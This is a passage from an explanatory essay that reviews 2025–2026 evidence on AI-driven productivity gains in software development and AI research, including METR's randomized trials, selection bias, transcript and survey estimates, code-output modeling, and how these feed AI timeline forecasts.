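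Data from AI companies also point to a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived the estimates from an index of benchmark scores rather than from METR's direct measurements, and because some internal requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete. But these problems would have to cause very large errors to account for the whole gap.

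## What later measurements say about speedup and self-reports

Mowshowitz wrote in July 2025 that people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up cannot be trusted, and he called for a repeat of the trial with experienced AI users. By early 2026 there were plenty of experienced users, but many would no longer work without AI, so researchers who still wanted to estimate the speedup had to use weaker methods, including self-reports.

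### METR's second trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR assigned tasks to the two conditions as before. Many open-source developers had by then moved to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

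In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The returning developers had gone from a slowdown to a probable speedup, but the trial can't show why. The models had improved and the developers had gained more practice, so the change is consistent with both Shear's argument about inexperience and the simpler explanation that AI got better. The new recruits' result is slight evidence against Mowshowitz's other explanation, because he would expect AI to help more in small, new projects than in large, mature ones. But the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

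METR considers the data very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The lower pay probably made developers choosier too.

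Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished no AI-disallowed tasks. This undermines the randomized comparison, because if developers abandon the longest AI-disallowed tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long the first task had taken.

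### How missing tasks hide a speedup

Random assignment makes the AI and no-AI conditions comparable only for the tasks that developers submit. Suppose ten developers have ten tasks each, and every task takes 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of each developer's tasks take 95 minutes and the other two take 40. Four of the developers each withhold the two tasks that AI shortens most. Three more people, for whom AI halves the time of all ten tasks, refuse to join.

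| Tasks counted | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks of all 13 people | 13,000 | 9,900 | 24% |
| All tasks of the ten who joined | 10,000 | 8,400 | 16% |
| Only the tasks they submitted | 9,200 | 8,080 | 12% |

A trial with these developers would measure half the true saving. The withheld tasks account for about 4 percentage points of the error, and the people who refused to take part account for about 8. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of its developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. But it has no measurements for the people who refused, and they may be the heaviest users of AI.

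Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to be especially helpful. In the first trial, such forecasts were too high but partly identified the tasks where AI helped more. The withheld tasks therefore probably had above-average speedups, though perhaps smaller ones than the developers expected.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to estimate roughly how much selection might matter. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped the missing ones about as much as the best cases in the data, which gave a time saving of 20%.

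TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, and probably less than half was missing. But the calculation doesn't allow for anything close to a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, so the 20% is useful as an illustration but not as an upper limit.

### Estimates without a comparison group

Several researchers have tried to estimate AI's effect without asking anyone to stop using it. METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code and also surveyed technical workers. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred the effect from how much code Anthropic produces. The research group Epoch AI studied the people who build Codex at OpenAI.

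Most of these estimates are multipliers. A figure of 2x means the same work would take twice as long without AI, so the returning developers' 18% reduction in time is about 1.2x.

| Source | What it measures | Estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's transcripts | Time saved on tasks that seven METR staff did with Claude Code | 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person | Too high |
| METR's survey | Workers' own estimates of their gains | 1.4x to 2x in value, 3x in speed | Probably too high |
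| Kwa | Research output per person at Anthropic | About 2.5x | Too high if the extra code is padded or barely useful; too low if AI also helps with other work |
| Epoch AI | Share of working days with output worth 24 hours or more of unassisted work | 8%, up from 2% a year earlier | Too high as a guide to time saved |

METR's transcripts date from January 2026. METR estimated time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. GPT-5 then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR checked 34 of these estimates against human ones. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three, and most were too high.

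A larger problem is that people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. Without AI, one staff member would have skipped about half of the checked work, measured by the time it would have taken. AI may save ten hours on an optional tool, but the tool may not be worth ten hours of work. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who gets a 4x speedup during four hours of coding and none during four hours of meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, or 2.5x overall. For these reasons, METR calls its range a soft upper bound.

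METR also asked several staff members to estimate their own time savings over a few days. All their answers were below the main estimates from the transcripts, whereas developers in the 2025 trial reported more speedup than was measured. This gives little reason to trust self-reports more, because the transcript estimates are probably too high.

The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others usually ran little more than one. Denicola wished he had tried something similar in the first trial. METR thinks that trials which time tasks one by one may miss gains from working this way, although some of the extra tasks may have little value.

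Epoch AI adapted METR's method to changes that OpenAI had already merged into Codex's public repository. Three language models estimated how long each change would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. The share of days totaling more than 24 hours started at 2%, but that was only two days out of 101. It was about 1% in the second half of 2025, then rose to 5% and 8% in the first two quarters of 2026. The rise is probably real, but the level is doubtful. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, a difference that could easily move a day above or below 24 hours. Without AI, the engineers would also have built less, or built it differently.

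METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026. It asked about value as well as speed, because AI can make a data dashboard quick to build without making it important. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three questions about value. Respondents estimated that their gain in value in March 2025 had been 1.3x. Developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI at about that time, but they were different people, and the trial measured speed rather than value.

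METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. METR suspects that they knew about the 2025 result and adjusted their answers to be more accurate, but they may have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

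The respondents had programmed with AI for an average of 19 months, and with agents for 7, so they are the kind of practiced users Mowshowitz wanted for a new trial.

**Code output.** Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. To work out what this means for research, Kwa began with a standard economic formula:

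Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If C grows eightfold and N stays the same, Y grows by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, which gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, and the formula's estimate stayed between about 2.75x and 2.9x. If extra code were of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

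The answer depends more on β, which Kwa chose based on what colleagues found reasonable. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the first formula would give 1.9x. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. Using data from METR's first trial, Kwa estimates that developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If AI has inflated Anthropic's line count by 1.8 times, a value near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is about 2x. Researchers may also write code they barely need because writing it has become easy or fun. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above 2x, though others at METR disagree with the modeling and the conclusion.

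Company data give another reason not to equate code with output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, much as METR's studies of unmergeable code would suggest.

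### A trial in which everyone uses AI

In November 2026 METR tried an experiment that avoids the selection problem, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

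Nobody had to work without AI and nobody chose the task, so the main biases of the second trial don't arise. But the 1.8x figure compares one model with another, not with doing the job by hand, so it can't replace the missing estimate of AI's total effect. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so an AI can test one idea after another, while a maintainer's standards are harder to check automatically. METR describes the work as a pilot, and a single task can't show whether the newer model helps as much on other tasks.

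### Staff surveys and AI timelines

Forecasters care about these numbers because AI that speeds up AI research would bring better AI sooner, which could speed up research further. When METR published the first trial, it said it had become more pessimistic about using simple staff surveys to track this process inside AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, said the trial had led him to expect powerful AI somewhat later.

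METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including the small sample, the framing of the questions and METR's earlier research on how poorly people judge such things. METR now recommends that companies survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the gains than the workers themselves, and ask about value rather than speed.

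Forecasters also kept using self-reports because they had nothing better. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the speedup of programmers at AI companies their preferred basis for predicting when AI will automate coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo estimated this speedup at 2x. He treated the second trial's result of 1.04x for new recruits as roughly a lower bound, and gave some weight to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4x.

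The AI Futures Project, the group behind these forecasts, changed them sharply in November after METR examined Anthropic from the inside. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

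This evidence doesn't depend mainly on workers' beliefs about their own speed, but it has other weaknesses. The acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. The 80% is a tentative judgment. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

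Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of this happening by November, even with their most aggressive model. They now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's assessment was their biggest single source of evidence.

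Progress also depends on computing power, so 1.7x faster progress requires a larger gain in researchers' productivity. Kwa cites a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress is proportional to research labor raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, 1.7x faster progress requires about 2.6x as much effective labor, which is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5x. The match is encouraging, but both figures rely on data from Anthropic and neither comes from an experiment.

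Distrusting self-reports can also lead to earlier forecasts. One of the methods in the November update extrapolates how quickly AI's contribution to research is growing. If Anthropic's staff have reported their gains accurately, it gives December 2027 for the AI researcher. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speedup has come since, growth must have been steeper, and the method gives July 2027. In 2025 a disappointing measurement made Kokotajlo expect powerful AI later, but a low estimate of past speedup can make the forecast earlier once other evidence points to a large speedup today.

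Mowshowitz responded to METR's assessment within days in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Neither the doubled pace nor the lack of clear bottlenecks surprised him, and he made only minor changes to his views. He was more surprised that METR's own team had not expected this. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. He also asked why people had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal pace.

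That question is slightly at odds with his 2025 warning about self-reports. A company can compare its models' scores over time, which is better evidence than a programmer's impression of a week's work. But the public has to trust the company for much of that evidence, and AI companies have commercial reasons to present their progress as fast.
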